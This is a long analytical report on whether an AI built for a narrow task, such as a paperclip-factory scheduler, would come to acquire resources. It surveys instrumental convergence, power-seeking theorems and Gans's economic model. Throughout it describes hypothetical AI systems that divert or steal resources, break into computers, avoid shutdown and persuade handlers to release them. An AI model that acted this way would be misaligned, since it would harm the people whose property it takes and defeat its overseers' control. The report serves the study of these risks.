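# Would an AI built for one narrow task learn to acquire resources and trade?

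## What the question is and what acquisition would require

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues one trivial goal with very great ability. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He wrote that if programmers gave a system that goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip plants. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later added the detail that the AI was "designed to manage production in a factory", in a sentence that the economist Joshua Gans quotes in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018).

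Bostrom's system has general intelligence, although the factory makes it sound like a narrow machine that got out of hand. In the 2003 paper he grants that specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, may be feasible, but he writes about the general kind, which makes its own plans. People who retell the story often give the system more capabilities. In a review on the website Fourmilab, the factory's computer manages acquisition and has an internet connection before it becomes superintelligent. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, makes the bad ending depend on whether the system can improve itself.

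The system in Bostrom's example starts with wide abilities, such as finding materials, money and computing power, bargaining for them, or taking what others hold. A narrower system might only be able to schedule machines, for example by assigning a coil of wire to a particular machine at ten o'clock. When the wire runs out, the best schedule it can produce leaves the machines idle. The question is whether a system built for a job like this would come to have the wider abilities.

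### What is narrow about a narrow system

The word "narrow" can describe a task, a goal or an ability. A task is narrow when the job is small, like the scheduling job above. A goal is narrow when it can be stated in one line, such as the number of paperclips made. An ability is narrow when the system is good at one kind of problem and useless at the rest. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a system can be narrow in one respect and very broad in the others.

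Deep Blue, the chess computer, had a narrow task and narrow ability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, use it as their example of a superhuman player, but it could do nothing outside chess. A general-purpose model, usually a language model, is trained on broad data and then put to many different jobs. If a firm gave such a model only the scheduling job, its task would be as narrow as Deep Blue's, but it would still have whatever it had learned in training about purchase contracts and haggling. Bostrom's paperclip superintelligence has a narrow goal but broad abilities, and its job is about as broad as a job could be, because turning a planet into paperclips takes mining, chemistry and probably politics.

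In this report, a *narrow optimiser* is a system built and rewarded for one task, whatever else it can do. This includes both a scheduler trained from scratch on schedules and a general-purpose model used for scheduling. There is no reason to expect the same answer for both.

The definition also refers to what the builders reward, which may differ from what the system ends up pursuing. Two versions of the paperclip example differ on this point. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on a forum about rationality and AI, credits the first mention to a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He later said that the humans in his version had given the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to us. In the factory version, the AI has exactly the goal somebody wrote down. Either could happen with a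 real scheduler, whose owner may reward the wrong thing, or may reward the right thing and get a system that pursues something else.

### Goals, abilities and moves

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues to help reach another goal. For the factory controller, paperclips could be the final goal and steel an instrumental one. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. Bostrom (2012) gave the claim its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*, and noted that instrumental goals need not feel like anything or work like an appetite. For example, most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file them.

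*Resource acquisition* means gaining control of materials, money, energy, computing power or access, by trade, persuasion or taking. It includes both routine purchases and theft.

A system's *capability* is what it can do when it tries, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do when nobody asks for it. A general-purpose model that runs the plant's schedule may be able to write a supplier a persuasive letter, and the engineers could test that capability by asking for one. To learn about its propensity, they would have to leave it alone with the schedule, let the wire run low and see what it did. The psychologist Steven Pinker uses a similar distinction in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book. He writes that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not determine a system's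 final goals, but he disagrees about what follows, because a controller that does not value steel for its own sake may still have an instrumental reason to acquire it.

The *action space* is the set of moves a system can make in its environment. The scheduler can only assign coils to machines. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation, such as "if the queue at machine 2 is longer than forty minutes, send the next coil to machine 3". In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and those followed by reward become more likely. The controller might practice on a million simulated shifts, with reward for every box of paperclips, until its policy fills a lot of boxes.

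Something is *emergent* if it appears in training without anyone designing or directly rewarding it. Suppose after those shifts the controller keeps a spare coil waiting beside each machine. Its builders rewarded boxes and never mentioned spare coils, so the habit is emergent. It is also a very small case of holding on to resources, though the plant already owned everything the controller is holding.

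A policy need not contain a goal at all. The rule about machine 2 mentions queues and coils, and the paperclips figure only in the reward that shaped it. At the other extreme is the true maximiser, which Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines by how it chooses: it outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online encyclopaedia with much on AI alignment, puts the same idea in symbols. Write $\Pi$ for the set of policies the system could follow and $U$ for the amount of whatever it values. The system then picks

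$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi],$$

the policy with the highest expected $U$. For the factory, $U$ counts paperclips and has no term for steel. If the best policy in $\Pi$ involves buying steel, the system buys steel anyway. But $\Pi$ can contain only policies built out of moves in the action space. For the pure scheduler no member of $\Pi$ buys anything, and no amount of cleverness in the maximising changes that.

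### Four conditions

For a system to go out and acquire a resource that nobody told it to acquire, roughly four things have to be in place:

1. *Incentive*: the resource would help with what the system pursues, or with what its training rewards.
2. *Knowledge*: the system represents the resource and some way of getting it.
3. *Skill*: the system can carry out the steps that obtain it.
4. *Access*: the action space allows those steps.

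Bostrom's superintelligence has all four from the start, so it is hard to tell from his example which of them acquisition depends on. An argument map of his book from a German university, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, separates some of them by listing the "cognitive and physical means" to bring resources under control as a different premise from the theses about goals. The cognitive means roughly correspond to skill, and the physical means to access.

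What a system will do also depends on its propensity to acquire resources. A model might meet all four conditions and still not take the steel because it learned in training to stay within its job.

### A controller short of steel

Suppose the plant needs ten tonnes of steel wire this week and has six. The controller could order four more tonnes at the list price, bargain with a supplier for a better deal, or divert four tonnes that the firm's other plant has set aside. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, retells the paperclip story with a similar progression, in which the machine collects paperclips, then also buys and steals them.

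If the controller earns reward for each box that leaves the line, it has an incentive for all three moves. A reward that only counts boxes is the same whether the steel was bought or diverted, and buying steel doesn't lower the reward unless somebody subtracts the price. But for the controller to have reason to acquire steel, doing so must beat its other options as well as doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket but can get one elsewhere for $400. The expensive ticket is better than staying at home, but it is still the wrong choice. Similarly, the controller might do better by cutting scrap or switching to a smaller paperclip than by ordering anything. And if taking steel yields more paperclips than buying it, a system whose only goal is paperclips has no reason to buy.

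Changing the reward can remove the incentive to acquire resources. A controller rewarded for how well it uses the wire in stock gains nothing from a delivery, and neither does one whose reward covers only the next hour if the delivery comes later. The notes in *Superintelligence 12* list short time horizons and easily satisfied goals among the factors that should make long-term investments less attractive. Capping the target is only a limited safeguard, at least for an ideal maximiser. The same notes report Bostrom's example of an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips and, after making them, keeps using resources to become more certain that there are ten.

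The scheduler probably represents steel only as a number that goes down. To order more on purpose, it would need to represent that an order today raises the number later. To bargain, it would need to represent a supplier with a lowest acceptable price, and to divert the other plant's stock, it would need to know that there is another plant. Arbital makes a similar point about computing power: a program will not see more of it as useful unless it understands that it is a program and performs better with more computing power. The same article mentions that a system could also learn to acquire resources without this kind of understanding. Suppose the scheduler's screen has a "low stock" checkbox, and during training the scheduler happens to tick it. Steel arrives, output rises, and training makes the scheduler more likely to tick it again. The scheduler has then learned to order steel without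 knowing what a supplier is. Bargaining seems much harder to learn by accident, since a supplier's reply depends on the particular offer.

The three moves also differ considerably in the skill they require. Placing an order means filling in a form. Bargaining means predicting a person and usually handling language. Diverting stock might take one edit in a shared inventory table, or it might require breaking into the other plant's computers or persuading its manager. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that AI systems may have very uneven skill profiles, and it lists social manipulation and hacking as separate strengths. It also reports his suggestion that one narrow skill can produce others, as when a system good at AI research builds itself social skills. Scheduling does not seem to be a skill that produces others in this way, but a general-purpose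 model may already have social skills before anyone assigns it to scheduling.

Access is the condition that the plant's owner controls most directly. The owner decides whether the controller has a purchasing account, an outgoing mail address, or write permission on the firm's inventory. Without any of these, the controller cannot make any of the three moves, however large the incentive. But a system with enough skill might gain access it was not given. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might persuade its handlers to let it out. The pure scheduler has no text channel and could not use one to persuade anyone.

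The schedule could instead be given to an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, often by using software tools. If the agent runs on a capable general-purpose model and has an email account and a login to the purchasing system, it already has most of the knowledge, skill and access it needs on the first day. We would still not know whether its reward or instructions give it an incentive, or whether it has the propensity to act on one without being asked.

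### Two positions

On one view, a narrow AI system will stay narrow unless wider abilities would bring in at least the resources spent on learning them, because neither a firm nor an AI system will otherwise invest in them. Gans observes that the factory AI, when switched on, has the goal of making paperclips and can learn how to make them, but has no special means of getting what belongs to others. It would have to learn that too, which uses up resources whether it learns to trade cleverly or to use violence, and he goes on to model an AI that decides against it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues similarly that the incentives for self-improvement are more complicated than the classic arguments for AI risk assume. The same reasoning applies to the people who pay for the system. A plant that already employs buyers has little reason to train its scheduler to haggle.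 One commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* argued that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a maximiser that never stopped optimising.

The opposing view is that resources help with almost any goal, so an AI can come to pursue them even if nobody builds in that drive. Bostrom holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice their instrumental reasons for acting. Steve Omohundro had earlier included resource acquisition among his "basic AI drives". Arbital compares this to passengers on a plane, who all bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they all enjoy buying tickets. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun similarly says that a sufficiently capable AI with a single manufacturing objective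 might acquire resources and resist being switched off without consciously seeking power. Holders of this view expect that a system that becomes good enough at making paperclips will eventually try to acquire steel.

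## Arguments from theory that resources help almost any goal

The expectation that a good enough paperclip system will try to acquire steel comes from an argument about a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do these things.

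### From a chess robot to an economic agent

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, explains the steps most clearly. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware. A better chess algorithm improves every later game, so a chess system has a strong reason to improve itself. But a botched change that altered its goal would also last, so the system has reason to study itself and make its goal explicit before changing anything.

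A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Omohundro relies on a theorem from microeconomics which says that an agent can lose resources and get nothing in return if it does not behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. Competitors look for such inconsistencies and profit from them, which pushes people and firms to become more consistent, but only where someone is currently exploiting an inconsistency. A system that can inspect itself could find and remove all its weaknesses in advance, provided this doesn't take too many resources. Its behaviour would then approach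 that of a rational economic agent.

Suppose an agent's utility function counts chess wins. The agent has reason to protect that function, to stay switched on, and to gather space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applied this argument to a chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. He concluded that this seemingly harmless goal gives the robot a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

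The word "economic" is slightly misleading here because it refers to consistent choice, not markets. When others hold the resources, Omohundro expects the system to be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". If the argument works, it gives us a reason to expect the system to acquire resources, but no particular reason to expect it to trade for them.

The part of Omohundro's argument about consistency looks doubtful even to people who accept his conclusion. Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't bet, or never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation in his analysis but is sceptical that optimisation forces agents into it. And a scheduler that cannot edit its own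 code never begins the process Omohundro describes.

The conclusion about resources doesn't depend on most of this. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on Omohundro's website, reduces the resource drive to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more. This argument assumes only that the system chooses means to an end. It also goes directly from "helps" to "should try to get", and most of the later objections are about that step.

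### Bostrom's version, with its exceptions

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues for instrumental convergence without assuming that self-improving systems become economic agents. He intends the claim to hold across a wide range of final goals and situations, though he focuses mostly on superintelligence.

Bostrom argues that resources would be valuable because an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into nearly anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Expansion would also take little effort, since the agent could settle a large part of the observable universe by building and launching a single self-reproducing space probe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from elsewhere, he argues, because it could use them to work out better uses for the planet and to guard it.

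He then makes an exception that people who cite the paper often leave out. He writes that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more, and that the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar powers. The factory controller belongs in both groups, because it has no space probes and deals with suppliers who know more about the steel market than it does. Bostrom's reasons therefore apply much more weakly to it than to the superintelligence he had in mind.

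### When an ideal agent takes what it finds

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into $n$ regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the actions it can choose from depend on the resources it allocates there. A resource is whatever makes further actions available. Steel and electricity count, and so does a technique, such as knowing how to draw rod into wire. The agent cares about the final state of the universe, which it values by adding up a utility for each region,

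$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i),$$

and it follows the best strategy that its resources allow.

Suppose one of the regions is the firm's other plant, and the controller's utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such an agent *indifferent* to the region. Their theorems show when an indifferent agent will interfere with the region anyway.

They define a *cheap lunch* as a course of action within a region that gives back everything it uses and brings in something new. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A van that drives to the other plant and returns with four tonnes of wire is a cheap lunch, if we ignore the diesel. Their first theorem is that if a cheap lunch uses only what the agent's best strategy leaves idle, at least one optimal strategy takes something from the region. This is a weak result, since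 the agent may simply have nothing to lose by taking something.

The second theorem is stronger. If the resources from the region make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region. The third drops the assumption of complete indifference. Write $u$ for the best utility the agent can get outside the region without the extra resources, $u'$ for what it can get with them, and $\Delta$ for the most that the region's own state can matter to it. Every optimal strategy takes from the region if

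$$u' > u + \Delta.$$

If the four tonnes of wire are worth 480 clips to the controller, and harming the other plant can lower the controller's utility by at most 300, the controller diverts the wire. So giving the controller concern for the other plant protects that plant only if the concern is large enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has weight zero, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent burns every bit in that region or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent still changes it, setting bits to 1 or burning them for energy to use elsewhere, until at most one 0 remains.

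Two earlier writers, Hall and Waser, had argued that powerful AI systems would behave well because cooperation and trade, like resources, are useful for almost any goal. In the model, the agent trades as long as trading brings in more than taking by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is reassuring only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also argue that plentiful matter and energy elsewhere would not by itself lead an AI to ignore humans, because an agent that can collect from both places has no reason to skip one unless collecting there uses more resources than it yields.

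Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems are easy to prove, and the results follow mostly from the assumptions. The agent knows every feasible strategy and picks the best one, which they concede makes it more or less omniscient. They describe what a powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it", and they say the model is not suited to working out when a more limited system would start behaving like this. The definition of a "cheap lunch" guarantees that the agent recovers the resources it uses to acquire more. Other agents appear in the model only as features of a region whose responses the agent can predict, so no supplier holds out for a better price. Of the four conditions, Benson-Tilsen and Soares derive the incentive and assume the knowledge, the skill and the access.

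### Counting end states

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues considered an agent whose reward we don't know. They modeled the agent as moving through a finite set of states and collecting a reward that depends on its current state. This model, called a Markov decision process, is the standard setting for reinforcement learning.

A small example shows how their theorem works. At the start of a shift, the controller has two actions. The first leads to one end state, where the line makes standard clips. The second leads to a choice among three other end states, say large clips, small clips and coloured clips. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action leads to three of the four, so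 it is best with probability 3/4.

This doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest number lies behind the second action. Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling to say what holds for "most" reward functions, and prove that optimal policies tend towards the options that keep more end states within reach. For end states like these, the result applies to agents that value distant rewards almost as much as near ones. A controller that discounts distant rewards heavily might take the first action just because its reward comes sooner.

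In their paper, "power" means the average, over the possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state onwards. If the rewards in the small case are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 after the first action. After the second, it can expect the largest of three draws, which averages 3/4. The second action therefore leads to more power, even though the controller gains only a choice of clips. Control over other people would count as power in this sense if it made more outcomes available, but the definition does not require it.

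The figure of 3/4 applies when we don't know the reward, but a factory owner knows something about it. If the owner rewards only standard clips, the first action is best, no matter how many end states the second can lead to.

### One more tonne of steel

For a narrow optimiser with a known reward, we can do the sum directly. Suppose that one tonne of steel makes 120 clips, the controller starts with one tonne, and a second tonne costs the worth of 10 clips. If the action space contains no "order steel" action, the best policy makes 120 clips. Add the action, and the best policy orders the second tonne and comes out with

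$$240 - 10 = 230$$

clips net. The controller has the same goal and schedules no better than before, so the whole gain of 110 comes from one added move. Ordering remains the best choice until the price reaches 120.

Now suppose the owner wants 110 clips and gives no credit for more. The first tonne already covers the target, so ordering a second lowers the net result from 110 to 100. The "order steel" action is still available and a tonne still makes 120 clips, but the AI no longer has an incentive to order a second tonne.

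The 2012 version of Bostrom's capped example, the system that keeps checking its paperclips, applies only if the extra resources have no relevant cost to the agent. We can put that into the sum. Let $q$ be the probability that the first tonne is defective and makes nothing, and assume that the second tonne is sound. Without an order the controller expects $110(1-q)$. With one it gets $110 - 10 = 100$ for certain. Ordering is better when

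$$110q > 10,$$

that is, when $q$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the steel were free, any doubt at all would justify the order. A capped target therefore works quite well as a safeguard when acquisition is expensive and the controller can be fairly sure of its stock, and badly when acquisition costs nothing.

### From useful to pursued

The second tonne makes 120 more clips at any price, but it is worth ordering only if the price is below 120. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the general point by splitting Bostrom's thesis into two claims, that resources would be valuable for an AI to have and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. He finds the first plausible for some of the goals on Bostrom's list but denies that the second follows from it. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't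 value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk.

Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs us. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low has already assumed something about the agent's desires. His answer seems right for an agent we know nothing about, but it is less convincing for a factory controller, whose costs come in the same units as its reward. A controller that can place an order in a second loses less production than one that needs an hour, so more skill does make acquisition cheaper there, though it can't reduce the price of steel to zero.

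Gallow then tests the second half of the thesis. He takes an ideally rational agent, draws its desires at random from all possible desires, and works out whether the agent is more likely than chance to choose some kinds of action over others. He finds that it is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards having more choices later. The bias towards later choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. But he finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such, and an agent can gain resources while reducing its later choices. For example, a controller that spends its whole budget on ten tonnes of one gauge of wire has more steel than before but can make fewer kinds of clip.

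Random desires are a strange model of a narrow optimiser, though. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire. In the factory example, this objection supports the claim that an AI would seek resources. If we know that the controller's goal favours getting steel, we don't need to know whether most goals do. But we can't infer from its need for wire that it would also seek money and computing power without limit.

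Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems will seek power and be hard to align. According to Tarsney, Thorstad argues that the theorems from the reinforcement learning literature don't show what they are supposed to and don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney adds that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards over time, and a particular kind of environment, such as the independent regions of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. A result with such premises can't establish much about the wide range of goals and situations that Bostrom's thesis covers.

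Tarsney accepts this criticism and tries to save what is right in the idea with a more general proof. He describes an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, with an outcome at the end of each branch. The agent's power at any point is the set of probability distributions over outcomes, or *lotteries*, that it could bring about from there. He also assumes a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, rules nothing out, and is not indifferent among all outcomes.

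Suppose one option lets an agent do everything a second option would, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to take the first option. If that option extends the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can expand an agent's options in this way, though he admits this involves quite a bit of idealisation. Real choices rarely have this form. For example, if the controller spends money on steel, it can no longer use that money to repair a machine.

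For choices with trade-offs we would need a way of comparing different kinds of power, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking will do the job. His proof uses an example that we can work through with four outcomes:

- With the first option, the agent strikes out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3.
- With the second, it picks one outcome to have probability 1/2, and the other three have probability 1/6 each.

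An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for every outcome except one, which it values at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Whether a random agent is likely to take the first option depends on which kind is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of its goals.

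Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would benefit from such power, so the trade-offs matter less. Where many agents hold power and seeking more is risky, he thinks convergence may predict relatively little. A controller that depends on its suppliers, its owner and the electricity company is clearly in the second situation.

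He also considers agents that are averse to seeking power even when it would serve their other goals. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the possibility of aversion doesn't change which way we should expect it to lean. This argument doesn't carry over to a general-purpose model whose developers deliberately trained it to stay within its job, because reasoning from ignorance doesn't account for how that training changed the model's propensity.

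### Trained agents and optimal ones

The agents in these proofs are optimal or ideally rational, whereas a real controller does what it learned to do in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for this difference in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns one goal from the set of goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Building on the earlier theorems, they prove under simplifying assumptions that an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or avoid shutting down, is likely to avoid it. This is because training leaves open how much the agent values states it never encountered, and more of those states are available to an agent that keeps running.

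Their result is about shutdown, but a similar problem arises with steel wire. Suppose the controller trained only on shifts with plenty of wire. It could have learned to fill boxes, to fill boxes from the wire in stock, or to keep every machine busy, and all three would have earned about the same reward. If the wire then runs out and there is an order button, a controller with the first goal has reason to press it, but one with the second does not. A controller with the third goal has reason either to press it or to run the machines empty.

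This reasoning assumes that the controller learned a goal and can pursue it competently in a situation it has never seen. A controller that has never encountered an empty rack might keep assigning coils that aren't there. The builders would also find it hard to be sure that training never rewarded an accidental acquisition, like the tick in the "low stock" box. Unlike these proofs, experiments such as those with hide-and-seek agents, discussed later, can test what training produces.

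### Plans that never come up

A competent planner with an incentive to acquire resources may still never consider doing so. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives the example of a system that controls an electricity grid and never considers plans that involve seeking power. A planner chooses the best of the plans it considers, so one that searches only over switching and load would never evaluate a plan to take over a neighbouring grid. Carlsmith is not sceptical of convergence in general, and calls power "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives" (quoted in Tarsney).

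The same is true of the pure scheduler, which searches only over assignments of coils to machines. A general-purpose model is harder to confine this way, because it generates plans from everything it learned in training, and ordering more wire is an obvious step when wire runs low. Its narrowness has to come from its instructions, its permissions or a tendency to avoid certain plans.

Even if the system considers a plan, it may lack the skill to carry it out. Omohundro's answer is self-improvement. In his talk he argues that an intelligent system will treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and that there are "a million ways to get around constraints". This assumes a system that is already good at solving many kinds of problems, which the scheduler is not.

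Even a system that could teach itself to bargain might have no reason to. Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement among his convergent goals but adds that an agent may prefer less knowledge and intelligence if acquiring or storing them takes too many resources, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain. Similarly, a controller in a plant with a good purchasing department can get its four tonnes of wire by telling a buyer that supplies are low. Learning to haggle would be worthwhile only if the controller could save more on the buyer's price than the learning cost, and none of the theorems includes that cost.

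## Economic models in which an AI must pay for the power to acquire

Gans's model of the paperclip AI centers on the resources that learning uses up, which those theorems leave out. He first circulated the paper in 2017 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2026. He accepts that more resources would mean more paperclips, and works out when the power to take them would use up more resources than it brings in.

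### The jungle

Standard economic models assume that everyone finds it worthwhile to take part in a market. Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, objects that a superintelligent AI might instead get what it wants through violence or persuasion. He therefore uses the *jungle economy* of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which agents differ in power and the stronger can take everything the weaker hold. Using power takes no resources, and the weak cannot join forces to prevent theft, as people do through police and courts.

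Gans ranks humans by strength $s$, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and gives each human $f(s)$ units of resources. He then adds one AI that makes paperclips and starts with no resources. Under Proposition 1, an AI that is already stronger than every human takes all the resources if it would still gain from one more unit when it held nearly everything.

Neither condition is obviously true of a factory AI. A paperclip plant needs metal and machines, and flour wouldn't help it make more clips. Gans addresses this by letting the AI spend resources on research into making clips from other materials. It keeps spending until the last unit of research makes only one more unit of material usable, or until there is nothing left to convert.

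The AI also has to become strong. Its strength is zero when somebody switches it on, and Gans assumes that raising it to $s$ uses up $c(s)$ units of resources, with each further step costing at least as much as the one before. Strength makes no paperclips by itself, but it lets the AI take the resources of everyone weaker. If the AI builds its strength up to $y$, it keeps

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y),$$

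which is what it takes minus what it spent on becoming able to take it.

Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the AI goes all the way to $y=1$. The simplest is that $f(s) > c'(s)$ for every $s$, meaning that each human holds more than the added cost of becoming strong enough to rob them. Gans's second condition compares $f$ and $c'$ only at the top of the scale, but requires the cost of each further step to rise at least as fast as the endowments. This is a special case of the first condition, because the net gain from each further step is then smallest at the top.

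Suppose every human holds the same amount, so $f(s)=1$, and let $c(s)=ks^2/2$, where a higher $k$ makes power more expensive. The next human yields 1 and costs $ky$. If $k$ is below 1, the cost stays below the yield and the AI takes everything. If $k=2$, the two are equal at $y=0.5$, where the AI has taken 0.5, spent 0.25 and kept 0.25. If it took the other half as well, it would have spent 1 to take 1 and would keep nothing.

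| Cost of power, $k$ | Strength at which the AI stops | Taken | Spent on power | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

How far the AI goes also depends on how endowments are distributed. With $k=1.5$ and equal endowments, it stops two-thirds of the way up. If stronger humans own more, with $f(s)=2s$, the total is unchanged, but each human yields $2s$ and costs $1.5s$, so the AI has no reason to stop before it reaches the strongest.

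The same incentive to acquire resources therefore leads to quite different behaviour depending on $c(s)$, which Gans doesn't estimate for any real or imagined system. The model supports the idea that an AI might decline to become powerful because power is too expensive, but it gives no reason to think that power is expensive.

The model also assumes that the AI itself must give up production to gain power. This seems right for a controller trained from scratch on schedules, which would have to give up production to learn anything else. But the developer of a general-purpose model has already paid for the training that taught it whatever it knows about persuasion or breaking into computers. In the model, such an AI takes whatever its training already enables it to take. Suppose $k=2$ again, but the AI starts with strength 0.8 instead of 0. It can then take 0.8 of everything without giving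 up any production, even though it would never have given up production to reach that strength and won't give up any to increase it.

### The first step has to be free

In the example, the cost of power starts at zero and rises smoothly. Suppose instead that the AI must pay a fixed 0.1 before it can take anything from anyone, perhaps for a computer outside the plant. With $k=0.5$, the whole project is still very profitable:

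$$1 - 0.25 - 0.1 = 0.65.$$

But the AI can't start acquiring resources, because it has none to spend on the 0.1 and no strength to take that amount from anybody.

Gans sees this problem. He requires that at every stage the AI has already taken enough to pay for the next bit of power,

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds > c(y+dy),$$

and infers that $c(0)=0$, so the AI can take from the weakest human for free. If the first step is free, the cost rises smoothly and every human is worth robbing, the AI can work its way up to taking everything.

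A barrier partway through its growth can also stop the AI. Suppose $k$ is still 0.5, there is no entry fee, and getting past strength 0.3 requires a single payment of 0.4. By then the AI has taken only 0.3 in total, so it can't make the payment. It stays at 0.3 and keeps about 0.28, although it would have kept 0.35 if it could have reached full strength. A good firewall might work like this, by requiring an attacker to spend more at once than it has collected so far.

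These barriers only stop an AI that has to fund itself. A loan of 0.1 would be enough to start the project that has an entry fee, and a factory controller with a purchasing budget has something like a loan from the first day. An owner who wants to keep a system at zero must therefore consider how much it can spend as well as what it can do.

### Where trade fits

Gans says that philosophers usually explain the free first step by the AI's ability to persuade humans or trade services with them. This is awkward for his model, because the AI would have to use persuasion and trade before it had the resources to learn them. The cost $c(s)$ already covers "innovative ways of trading" as well as violence, and his column treats persuasion as a form of power.

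In the conclusion, Gans argues that self-regulating AIs will stay powerless and so will acquire resources only through voluntary trade, and that humans "cannot be made worse off" by a paperclip AI. But the jungle economy has no market, and an AI with no strength or resources has nothing to offer a steel merchant unless somebody first gives it materials or pays it for its work.

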